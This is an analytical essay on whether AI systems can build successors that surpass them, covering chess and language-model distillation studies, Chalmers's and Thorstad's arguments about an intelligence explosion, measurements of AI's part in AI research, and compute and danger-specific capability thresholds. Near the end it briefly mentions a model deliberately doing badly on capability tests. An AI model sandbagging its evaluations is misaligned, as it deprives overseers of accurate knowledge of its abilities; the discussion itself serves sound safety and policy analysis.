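The master-agent story doesn't by itself imply that descending chains end, because the scale with ε can represent the master and its sub-agents just as ordinals can, yet it allows endless descent. If humans are at 0 and the first maker is at 1, a chain could go through ε, ε², ε³ and so on, with each level infinitely smaller than the one before but still above 0. Every creation would be significantly below its maker by Alexander's definition for this scale. If each maker totally endorses its creation, though, the chain must end whatever scale we use, because Alexander's theorem about endorsement doesn't involve a scale.

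These counts are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that any of the creations exist. A maker at h+5 may be unable to build anything above h. It may also build a creation at h+1 straight away, which leaves no room for another generation above h. Finite chains of Alexander's idealized machines exist, but his results don't show that those machines are above people.

The limits restrict the number of generations but not the number of minds. If a maker at h+5 builds ten creations at h+4, each of those builds ten at h+3, and so on down to h+1, there will be 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 new minds above human level. The counts depend on every creation being weaker than its maker. A maker that relies on testing might build a creation more intelligent than itself, and the chain would then have room for more generations above human level.

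### Chess networks that imitate stronger programs

People already build weaker versions of strong AI systems by distillation, which means training a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. A superintelligence that was better than people at AI research could presumably distill models at least as well as they do.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled the chess engine Stockfish 16 into a neural network that doesn't search. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers)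 to predict these estimates. The network plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The student reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs, it was rated 2299, 414 points below its teacher, which was rated 2713 with 50 milliseconds per move. Ratings from games against people aren't comparable with ratings from games against programs. Memorization can't explain the student's strength, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Students with 136 million and 9 million parameters were rated 2156 and 2054 against programs, so a maker can also make a student weaker by making it smaller.

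It is less clear that the largest student exceeds the best humans. Ruoss and colleagues describe its play as grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label for networks of this kind. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings, and that none of these networks has a record in games with long time limits. The only results they know of outside online play come from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. The experiment therefore shows that a very strong program can have a weaker student that plays well, but not that the student exceeds the best humans.

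The student also lost some of its teacher's abilities. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect repetitions. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between plans until it lost its advantage. This happened because Ruoss and colleagues recorded the chance of winning as 100% whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, whether the mate took three moves or ten, so several moves could look equally good. They fixed this by consulting Stockfish when all of the student's top five moves seemed almost certain to win, so the teacher helped finish some of the games.

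Braun's experiment had a similar result with a much smaller teacher. The student had about 470,000 parameters, while the teacher had 13.4 times as many, and it learned from 20 million positions in the teacher's training data. Braun rated the student at 2,873 when it used 100,000 searches per move. That is 378 points below the teacher with the same amount of search, and close to the teacher's rating when the teacher used only 1,000 searches. These ratings come from 100-game matches against a limited version of Stockfish, so they are better for comparing student and teacher than for comparing either with people.

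In both experiments, the distilled student was roughly 400 points weaker than its teacher. With the same loss, a student whose teacher was 300 points above the best human would be weaker than that human, while one whose teacher was 800 points above would still be well ahead. A distilled mind therefore exceeds the best human only if its maker's lead is larger than the strength lost in distillation. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a student much stronger than its teacher, which is useful for a maker that wants to stay ahead.

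A student built to be weaker than its maker may not stay weaker if it later gets better tools. Monroe and colleagues distilled Leela, including its search, into a network with 191 million parameters. Without search, this network was rated 2466, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest student in the same tournament. When Monroe's group put the network into Leela's search in place of an older kind of network, Leela gained more than 100 rating points. Versions of Leela with networks of this design beat Stockfish in the final of one computer chess cup and won two other tournaments. A maker that built such a network as a weaker player could therefore misjudge how strong it would be once someone added search.

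Testing a single skill can also make a creation look stronger than it is. Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the same network only on chess puzzles. Its tactics improved more than those of any other version in their study, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

### Abilities that smaller language models lose

Language models have many more abilities than chess programs, so they are a better test of what a weaker creation keeps. Recent experiments suggest that distillation often passes on ways of reasoning better than facts. The experiments mostly compare student models with their teachers or with models that had ordinary training, so they don't show that a student would exceed the best humans.

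He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained student models with a billion parameters, using teacher models with up to 13 billion. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In distillation, it also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the possible next tokens. A moderate amount of distillation from the start of training improved both the students' reasoning and their recall of facts. When students had already had extensive ordinary training, distillation improved their reasoning but left them with worse recall than further ordinary training would have.

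The teacher's uncertainty helps explain this. Suppose the correct next word is the answer to an obscure question, and the teacher gives it a probability of only 20%. Ordinary training pushes the student towards 100%. If training gives equal weight to the text and the teacher, it pushes the student towards 60% instead. He and colleagues found that teachers were more confident about mathematics and instructions than about general text. They also sorted facts into five groups by the teacher's confidence. By the end of the earlier training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most confident group but only 5% in the least confident one. The teacher therefore gave little help with most of the facts the student still had to learn.

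Using the teacher only for words it was confident about, and ordinary training for the rest, largely fixed the loss of factual recall. With a teacher of 7 billion parameters, students scored 71% higher on reasoning than with ordinary training alone, and their factual recall was only one percentage point lower. After the final stage of training, the difference in recall disappeared and reasoning was still 32% better. So the loss came from the method of distillation and wasn't an unavoidable result of making a smaller model.

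Other studies also find that students learn patterns more readily than details. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distilled students memorize less of their training text than ordinarily fine-tuned models and handle new text better. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on long examples of reasoning that reached wrong answers, then tested it on the same questions. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 35%, whereas it should have collapsed if the model had memorized the answers. Training on correct examples raised accuracy only slightly more, to 36%.

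A student can also learn to imitate the style of its teacher's reasoning without learning to reason as well. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on questions that require recalling knowledge, including medical codes. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than a version that had its own reasoning training, and in several cases worse than versions that had none. Sometimes it wrote "Wait", as if to reconsider, and then kept its first answer. Other times it considered several options and chose a wrong one. A maker that judged this kind of student by how its reasoning looked would overestimate it.

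Giving a student a chosen level of ability is harder than choosing its size. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that predicts a student's error at predicting text from its size, the amount of training data and the teacher's own error. A student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. But for a student of a given size, improving the teacher helps up to a point and then makes the student worse. A superintelligence might therefore be a poor teacher for a small model. It might do better to train a medium-sized model first and have that model teach the small one. The formula predicts only error on text, and two students with the same error could still have different strengths.

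Smaller models can make up for some of their lost ability by looking things up. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) describes small models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and could consult relevant documents while answering. Some performed about as well as models more than ten times their size. On some tasks, however, the reasoning training helped only models above a certain size, so documents can make up for missing facts more easily than for a small model's inability to reason about them.

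## Whether gains grow or shrink from one generation to the next

A maker that doesn't mind being overtaken may build something better than itself, and its creation may do the same. Good argued that this would leave human intelligence far behind. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Chalmers makes explicit that if people designed this machine, it can also design one better than itself, because it is no better than the best machine people can design.

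By this reasoning, each generation is better than the last, but we don't know by how much. The gains could grow, stay the same or shrink. If they shrink quickly enough, even much later generations may be only slightly better than the first.

### The argument premise by premise

Chalmers gives three premises:

1. There will be AI (human-level or better).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (beyond every human).
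3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises depend on there being no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops systems from using their ability to create other systems. A nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors could each do this. He thinks the most likely defeaters involve motivation, such as people or machines not wanting to take the next step.

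For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that AI will probably come from a method that people can extend, since programmers can usually improve a program and researchers can refine a learning process. Some methods can't be extended this way. Human reproduction creates human-level minds, but doing it better wouldn't produce geniuses, and a more exact simulation of a brain wouldn't be smarter than the brain.

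The third premise is harder to support. Chalmers calls the first system to exceed every human AI₁, and its creator AI₀. He argues that every AIₙ will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is significantly more intelligent than itself, and that enough of these steps lead to superintelligence. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that he had defined a significant step as one of at least a fixed size, so the steps can't shrink below that size. This answers the objection as McDermott put it, but we still need a reason to think that every system can take such a step.

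Chalmers's reason is the proportionality thesis that any rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article focused on it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel that shows why the thesis matters. Suppose we trained a superteacher, who taught better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, and he expects the limits of the brain to reduce the gains. AI design may not have that limit. But the teaching argument has the same form as Good's, and its conclusion is hard to believe, so the form alone can't establish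 that there would be an intelligence explosion.

### The best level a system can create

Let c(x) be the highest level that a system of level x can create, counting only creations that the maker can pick out as good. Otherwise, c(x) would be unlimited for a program that prints every possible program.

Good's reasoning implies that c(x) rises with x, because better minds are better designers. Suppose c(x) = 0.9x + 20. A system at 100 can create one at 110, which can create one at 119, which can create one at 127.1. Each system can design better machines than its maker could, as Good expected, but no system in the sequence reaches 200.

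Proportionality rules this out. If one system's level is 10% higher than another's, the best system it can create must also be at least 10% higher, so c(x)/x must never fall as x rises. In the example, this ratio falls from 1.1 at level 100 to about 1.08 at level 110. If it stayed at 1.1, the 49th generation's level would be more than a hundred times the starting level. Chalmers needs the ratio to hold up for only one kind of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

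A creation threshold is a level at which c(x) crosses x, so that only systems above it can build something better than themselves. Suppose, for example, that c(x) = x + 0.1(x − 100) and that every system builds the best successor it can. The threshold is then 100.

| Generation | Line starting at 95 | Line starting at 105 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.5 | 105.5 |
| Second | 93.95 | 106.05 |
| Tenth | 87.0 | 113.0 |
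| Thirty-second | Below 0 | Above 200 |

Each line's distance from 100 grows by 10% per generation, and a system at exactly 100 can only build its equal. This formula satisfies proportionality, since c(x)/x rises with x, but the line that starts below 100 still declines. An explosion therefore requires both proportionality and a starting point above the threshold of 100.

Von Neumann's minimum level for automata is a threshold of this kind, but of complication rather than intelligence. Kelly's critical level is a threshold for minds. In The Technium, Kelly suggests that even chimpanzees are probably below this level, but he warns against assuming that people are above it, because we can imagine a greater mind without being able to build one. Chalmers thinks our ability to program computers gives some reason to believe we are above the threshold. He also points out that it could be far below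 us, if a much less intelligent system could improve itself.

A line of minds that starts above the threshold may still be unable to reach every possible mind, because c(x) may cross x again higher up. With c(x) = 0.9x + 20, every line moves towards 200, whether it starts above or below, so 200 is a ceiling for lines that start below it. A different c(x) could have both a threshold at 100 and a ceiling at 200.

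The threshold also depends on what the maker demands of its creations. If it insists on knowing their code and knowing that they are truthful, then by Alexander's theorem c(x) is below x at every level of ordinal intelligence, so no threshold exists.

### Thresholds with two abilities

With two abilities, the threshold becomes a boundary. Suppose that makers differ in design and testing, and that each ability in a creation depends partly on the maker's other ability. The creation's design score is the maker's design score plus a tenth of the amount by which the maker's testing score exceeds 100. Its testing score follows the same rule with the two abilities swapped. If the maker scores below 100 in one ability, the creation scores lower than the maker in the other.

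| Maker's design and testing | First creation | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| 110 and 95 | 109.5 and 96 | Both scores eventually rise |
| 110 and 85 | 108.5 and 86 | Both scores eventually fall |

The boundary is where the two scores add up to 200. A maker with 130 in design and 80 in testing is above it, and so is one with 80 in design and 130 in testing, although neither is better than the other at both. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, so no minimum score in either one marks the boundary.

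In both rows of the table, the first creation is worse than its maker at design and better at testing, so neither dominates the other. But in the first line, every creation from the seventh onwards is better than its maker at both, while in the second, every creation from the tenth onwards is worse at both. Which line will explode therefore can't be predicted from the direction of the first changes alone.

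### Chalmers's argument without a single measure

Chalmers accepts that there may be no single property of intelligence, so he restates his argument with two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, which means that we can create systems with more of it than we have, and that an increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the G of the systems it can create. H is an ability that we care about, and a large enough increase in G always produces an increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning.

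Let G′ be the highest G among the systems that a given system can create, which is c(x) for this one ability. Suppose people have a G of 100 and create a system with a G of 110, or 1.1 times as much. By proportionality, the new system's G′ is at least 1.1 times ours. Our G′ is at least 110, because we created a system at that level, so the new system can create one with a G of at least 121. Repeating this step takes G past any level.

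An explosion in G leads to one in H if every level of H has some level of G that guarantees it. This condition is weak, because H can meet it while growing much more slowly than G. If H rises by one point each time G doubles, a thousandfold increase in G adds only about ten points to H. But if H never passes 50 however large G becomes, G can explode without an explosion in H. Chalmers doubts that design ability correlates with happiness, though it may correlate with the ability to create happy systems.

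The restatement avoids part of the ranking problem, because G only has to rank the systems in one line of descent. It doesn't have to rank an octopus against a gorilla, or a good mathematician against a good writer. Chalmers also allows us to restrict the argument to a single type of system.

But G still has to be a number, and proportionality compares ratios of these numbers. "Programming ability" also covers several skills. If it combines design and testing, as in the table above, the early creations can't be ranked against their makers until someone decides how much each skill counts. A narrower G would make ranking easier but would be less likely to produce the abilities in H. Today's benchmarks correlate strongly, which is some evidence that G and H might rise together. But those correlations come from models that people built with many goals in mind, and they might not hold in a line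 of machines that selected only for G.

### Shrinking gains and changes of scale

Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. In his example, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this pattern with steady gains and with gains that shrink more slowly, all starting from 100.

| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 50 generations | Is there a limit? |
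|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 161 | 11,739 | No |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 125 | 156 | No |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (half the previous gain) | 121 | 121 | Yes, at about 121 |

The last line levels off about 21% above its start. The middle line grows without limit, but takes about 620 generations to double and more than 10¹⁹ to increase a hundredfold. So shrinking gains don't always imply a limit, though the absence of one may make little practical difference.

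These comparisons depend on the scale. The steady line goes from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1, so its gains are 10, 11 and 12.1 points, and growth seems to accelerate. If we replace each level with its base-ten logarithm, the levels become 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124, and every gain is about 0.041. Growth now looks steady, although the machines and their order haven't changed. Each gain is also a smaller percentage than the one before, so the gains are no longer proportional to the level.

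A creation threshold doesn't have this problem, because whether a creation ranks above its maker is the same on any scale that keeps the order. We can therefore learn from a ranking that a line of minds is rising, but not whether the gains are growing or shrinking.

Rescaling can even make a ceiling disappear. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that consists only of chess, in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1. If programs improve steadily towards it, their levels might be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If we replace each level I with 1/(1 − I), these become 2, 4 and 8, and perfect play becomes infinite. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which a program at 0.501 is only slightly better than one at 0.5. His choice seems right for chess, but it relies on judging how large the gaps between levels are, which is harder for minds far above ours.

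Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, has a maximum, the score of AIXI. People may be so far below it that we would see something very like an intelligence explosion, even though a maximum seems to rule out a real one. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, but says he can't rule it out. He adds that in a society of agents near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. So shrinking gains in score wouldn't necessarily have shrinking effects.

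### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He denies that there is good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He gives five reasons:

- Such growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
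- Good ideas become harder to find.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

The first reason is that fast growth may not last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead. A short period of rapid improvement in AI is therefore weak evidence that rapid improvement will continue for long.

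Thorstad compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but the researchers behind this became 18 times less productive. Machines that replaced human researchers would still find the easy ideas already taken.

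Machines could increase the number of people fishing, however, or at least the number of researchers. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between diminishing returns and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own capabilities. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a formula from the economics of research that makes this precise. Let A be the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power. With a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the amount of AI labour. The rate of progress is then proportional to

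A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, so doubling A makes progress about 2.5 times as fast and percentage growth accelerates. If β is 1.2 instead, the exponent is 0.6, so doubling A makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast and percentage growth slows.

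Thorstad's figures show that β is greater than 0, but acceleration stops only if β is at least as large as λ. This is a good reply to the claim that diminishing returns are enough to prevent explosive growth. It has less bearing on whether creations surpass their makers, because, as Ord points out, A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A million copies of one mind may do far more work than a single copy without being able to build a better mind.

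The arithmetic behind Thorstad's third objection is simple. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. For AI, the slow part might be building chip factories or generating electricity. This is a strong argument against unlimited acceleration. But as Ord notes, a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

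On physical limits, Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to them. Both can be right, because there may be little room left to improve hardware but a lot of room to improve the design of minds.

The fifth objection draws on a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues. They found that exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and in measures of protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

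The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. As Ord explains, Elo ratings are logarithmic. Adding 400 points to a player's rating multiplies its odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. If we measured chess ability by odds, the same programs would have improved exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply measures that show exponential growth, and this is one. But he could reasonably answer that nobody has shown that better odds at chess bring proportionately better design ability, as Chalmers's argument requires.

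Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is stronger. Chalmers compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. He says a fairly small difference in design ability led to this huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, and notes that many people more intelligent than Turing designed no computers. The example therefore gives little support to a claim about dozens or hundreds of later generations.

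Bostrom's later argument requires more than proportionality. In his model, intelligence rises at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each added unit of intelligence takes. If effort doubles whenever intelligence doubles and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For intelligence to reach infinity in a finite time, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by imagining that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort needed to improve hardware rose 18-fold, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

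His objections count most heavily against long periods of accelerating growth, but they don't rule out several generations of creations that each surpass their makers. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change the abilities of AI systems enough to matter for safety within a short time.

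### How long each generation takes

A line of creations can gain a great deal in each generation and still progress slowly if each generation takes years. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one improved system to the next. He argues that generation time matters more than the size of the gains for a singularity, the most extreme kind of growth, in which the level passes every finite number before some definite date.

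Economists usually model growth with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ,

in which A is the level of ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly greater than 1, there is a singularity. This suggests that any growth faster than exponential must lead to one, but Ord shows that it needn't. If A rises at a rate of A × log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential and yet stays finite at every date.

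In that equation, improvement is continuous. A maker, however, has to finish its creation before the creation can start work. Consider two lines with very different gains:

- In the first line, every generation takes a year and squares the level, from 10 to 100 to 10,000 and so on. After ten years, the level is 10¹⁰²⁴, which is enormous but finite.
- In the second line, every generation adds only 1 to the level but takes half as long as the one before. The first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months. Within two years, there have been infinitely many generations, and the level has passed every number.

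Ord proves that such a line reaches a singularity exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero but their total is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. In this model, rapidly growing gains normally produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity, whereas such growth is a rare special case in the continuous model.

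Nobody expects a real singularity of this kind, because generation times can't keep shrinking towards zero. Ord suggests that replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and that better ways of training a model from scratch take months. Software that directs a model's work can improve in seconds, but such loops soon run out of improvements if the model itself stays the same, a limitation that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had.

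A minimum generation time could produce several phases of growth. Suppose each generation improves the level by the same percentage. As AI takes over more of the research, generations become shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get shorter, growth is exponential, but much faster than before. Finally, the gains shrink as the line approaches a ceiling. Ord finds this sequence quite plausible. If it is right, observers could report growing, steady or shrinking gains from the same line, depending on when they looked.

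Ord's approach also solves part of the problem of scale. If a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too. Switching between them can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't create or remove a singularity. This works only if both measures are unlimited. The average time an AI system works before making a mistake, for example, could become infinite, but that would mean only that the system had become perfectly reliable at the tasks being measured. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizons published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and an infinite time horizon wouldn't show that the model had every ability a person has.

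### Measurements of AI's part in AI research

AI systems already help build their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code in its early years, began using chatbots for short pieces of code in 2023, and began using agents that could write whole files in 2025.

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use coding agents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of the median researcher's daily spending. This spending was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

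Both companies are reporting on themselves and sell the systems they describe. Their accounts also describe how much people use AI, which can rise much faster than the progress it produces. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps improve an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Suppose an orchard has 80 low apples, which take a person one minute each to pick, and 20 high ones, which take ten minutes each. A robot that can reach only the low apples picks 80% of the crop but saves only 80 of the 280 minutes, or 29%. Similarly, a model could write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the research.

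AI could speed up research without starting an explosion. An AI with fixed abilities would make the discoveries within its reach, and after that research would be as hard as before. Progress keeps accelerating only if each AI helps to build a more capable one, and the improvement is large enough to make up for the easier discoveries having already been made.

METR has tried to measure results directly using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work involved. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work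 for each 1% of extra speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

It then gave six AI models the same task, with a budget of up to $10,000. At the estimated human rate, that sum would pay for a speed-up of about 4%. The models started from a record set in March 2026, after people had found most of the 82 improvements, and made only small contributions. This is better evidence than the companies' accounts, because it comes from outside the developers and measures the improvement itself. But it covers one narrow task with few easy gains left, so models might do better on newer problems.

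Economists are also studying what such measurements imply for future growth. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) introduces a paper by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, which sets out simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. METR wants to forecast whether progress, already rapid over the past five years, will accelerate. The models can show which measurements matter but can't replace them.

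Ord doubts that any measurement over a limited period could settle the question. Gains that are growing now may shrink later, or the reverse, so current returns are only limited evidence about later returns. Small measurement errors also matter a great deal near the border between accelerating and fading growth. In the formula for AI labour, a measured exponent of 1.05 ± 0.1 would be consistent with both.

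The growth in computing power makes it even harder to tell how much AI itself contributes to progress. According to World Commerce Review, the total stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, an increase of more than a hundredfold in four years. A new model may be better than the one that helped build it because its developers had far more computers. People also still direct much of the work. To estimate c(x), researchers would have to give successive models the same computers and time, leave them to build the best successors they could, and compare the results.

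## What chains of creation imply for capability thresholds

Nobody has measured how good a successor each AI model could build by itself, but governments and developers already set capability thresholds. When a model crosses one, its developer has to test it more, guard it better or restrict its use. Some thresholds use a single proxy for capability, usually the amount of computing used to train the model. Others set a separate level for each danger, such as help with cyberattacks. A few are based on how much AI contributes to AI research, and these come closest to measuring what a model could create.

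### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

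The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that training a large language model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, just above it.

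California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and the state's technology department must review these definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

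Training compute avoids the ranking problem by measuring something other than ability. It puts all models in a single order, apart from ties. Ratios are also meaningful, because zero operations means no training. But a new model can outperform an older one that was trained with more compute, and the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

By the AI Act's underlying test, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This requires ranking models by capability, and it is unclear how to rank a model that is better than the most advanced ones at chemistry but worse at everything else. The standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model can fall below it without becoming any less dangerous.

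A developer whose model is above the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it can't rely on safeguards it has added in that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists some of the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set.

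The threshold's value may be out of date. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

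### Separate levels for separate dangers

Developers' policies set capability levels for particular dangers. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, which is above High. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month and treats it as having reached CB-1, which covers making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which covers new kinds.

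Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives two reasons: the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in these tests, and it didn't improve on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts.

When each danger has its own levels, nobody has to decide whether a model that is Critical in cybersecurity outranks one that has reached CB-1. The levels within each danger are still ordered, and someone still has to combine many test results into one verdict, but the results for a single danger have more in common than skill at hacking and biology do.

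Levels of this kind can also separate models that a general ranking would group together. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is cheaper than Opus 5.5, but its skill at cyberattacks is comparable to that of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) gives this skill as the reason Sonnet 5.5 is the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards.

Anthropic also sometimes reasons from a general ranking. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the "capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. It reached a similar conclusion about Claude Sonnet 5. In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed very low alignment risk, partly because the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5.

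This reasoning is sound if the older model is at least as good as the newer one at every ability that matters for the danger. It is weaker if the older model is only better overall. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 70 in either biology or hacking. An older model scores 65 in both, while a newer one scores 72 in biology and 50 in hacking. The older model has the higher average, 65 to 61, but the newer one has crossed the danger level in biology. Anthropic also tests for separate dangers, so it doesn't depend on the general ranking alone.

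### One index or a profile

A single index is simple, and a developer can't evade it by choosing tests. If a model has an even chance of reaching the danger level on any one test, a developer that runs five independent tests has a 97% chance of finding at least one on which the model falls short, and could report only that result. A fixed formula that covers all five tests removes that choice. An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index would also put most pairs of models in a reasonable order, because models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly.

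Another advantage of compute is that developers know it in advance. The AI Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be before training starts. Developers can't test a model's abilities until it exists, and a model that deliberately does badly on those tests doesn't lower its training compute.

The case for profiles is that dangerous abilities can vary separately from general ability. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model rivals Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Separate levels reward a developer for holding back dangerous skills, whereas an index counts those skills like any others, so a developer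 could lower its model's index by neglecting harmless ones.

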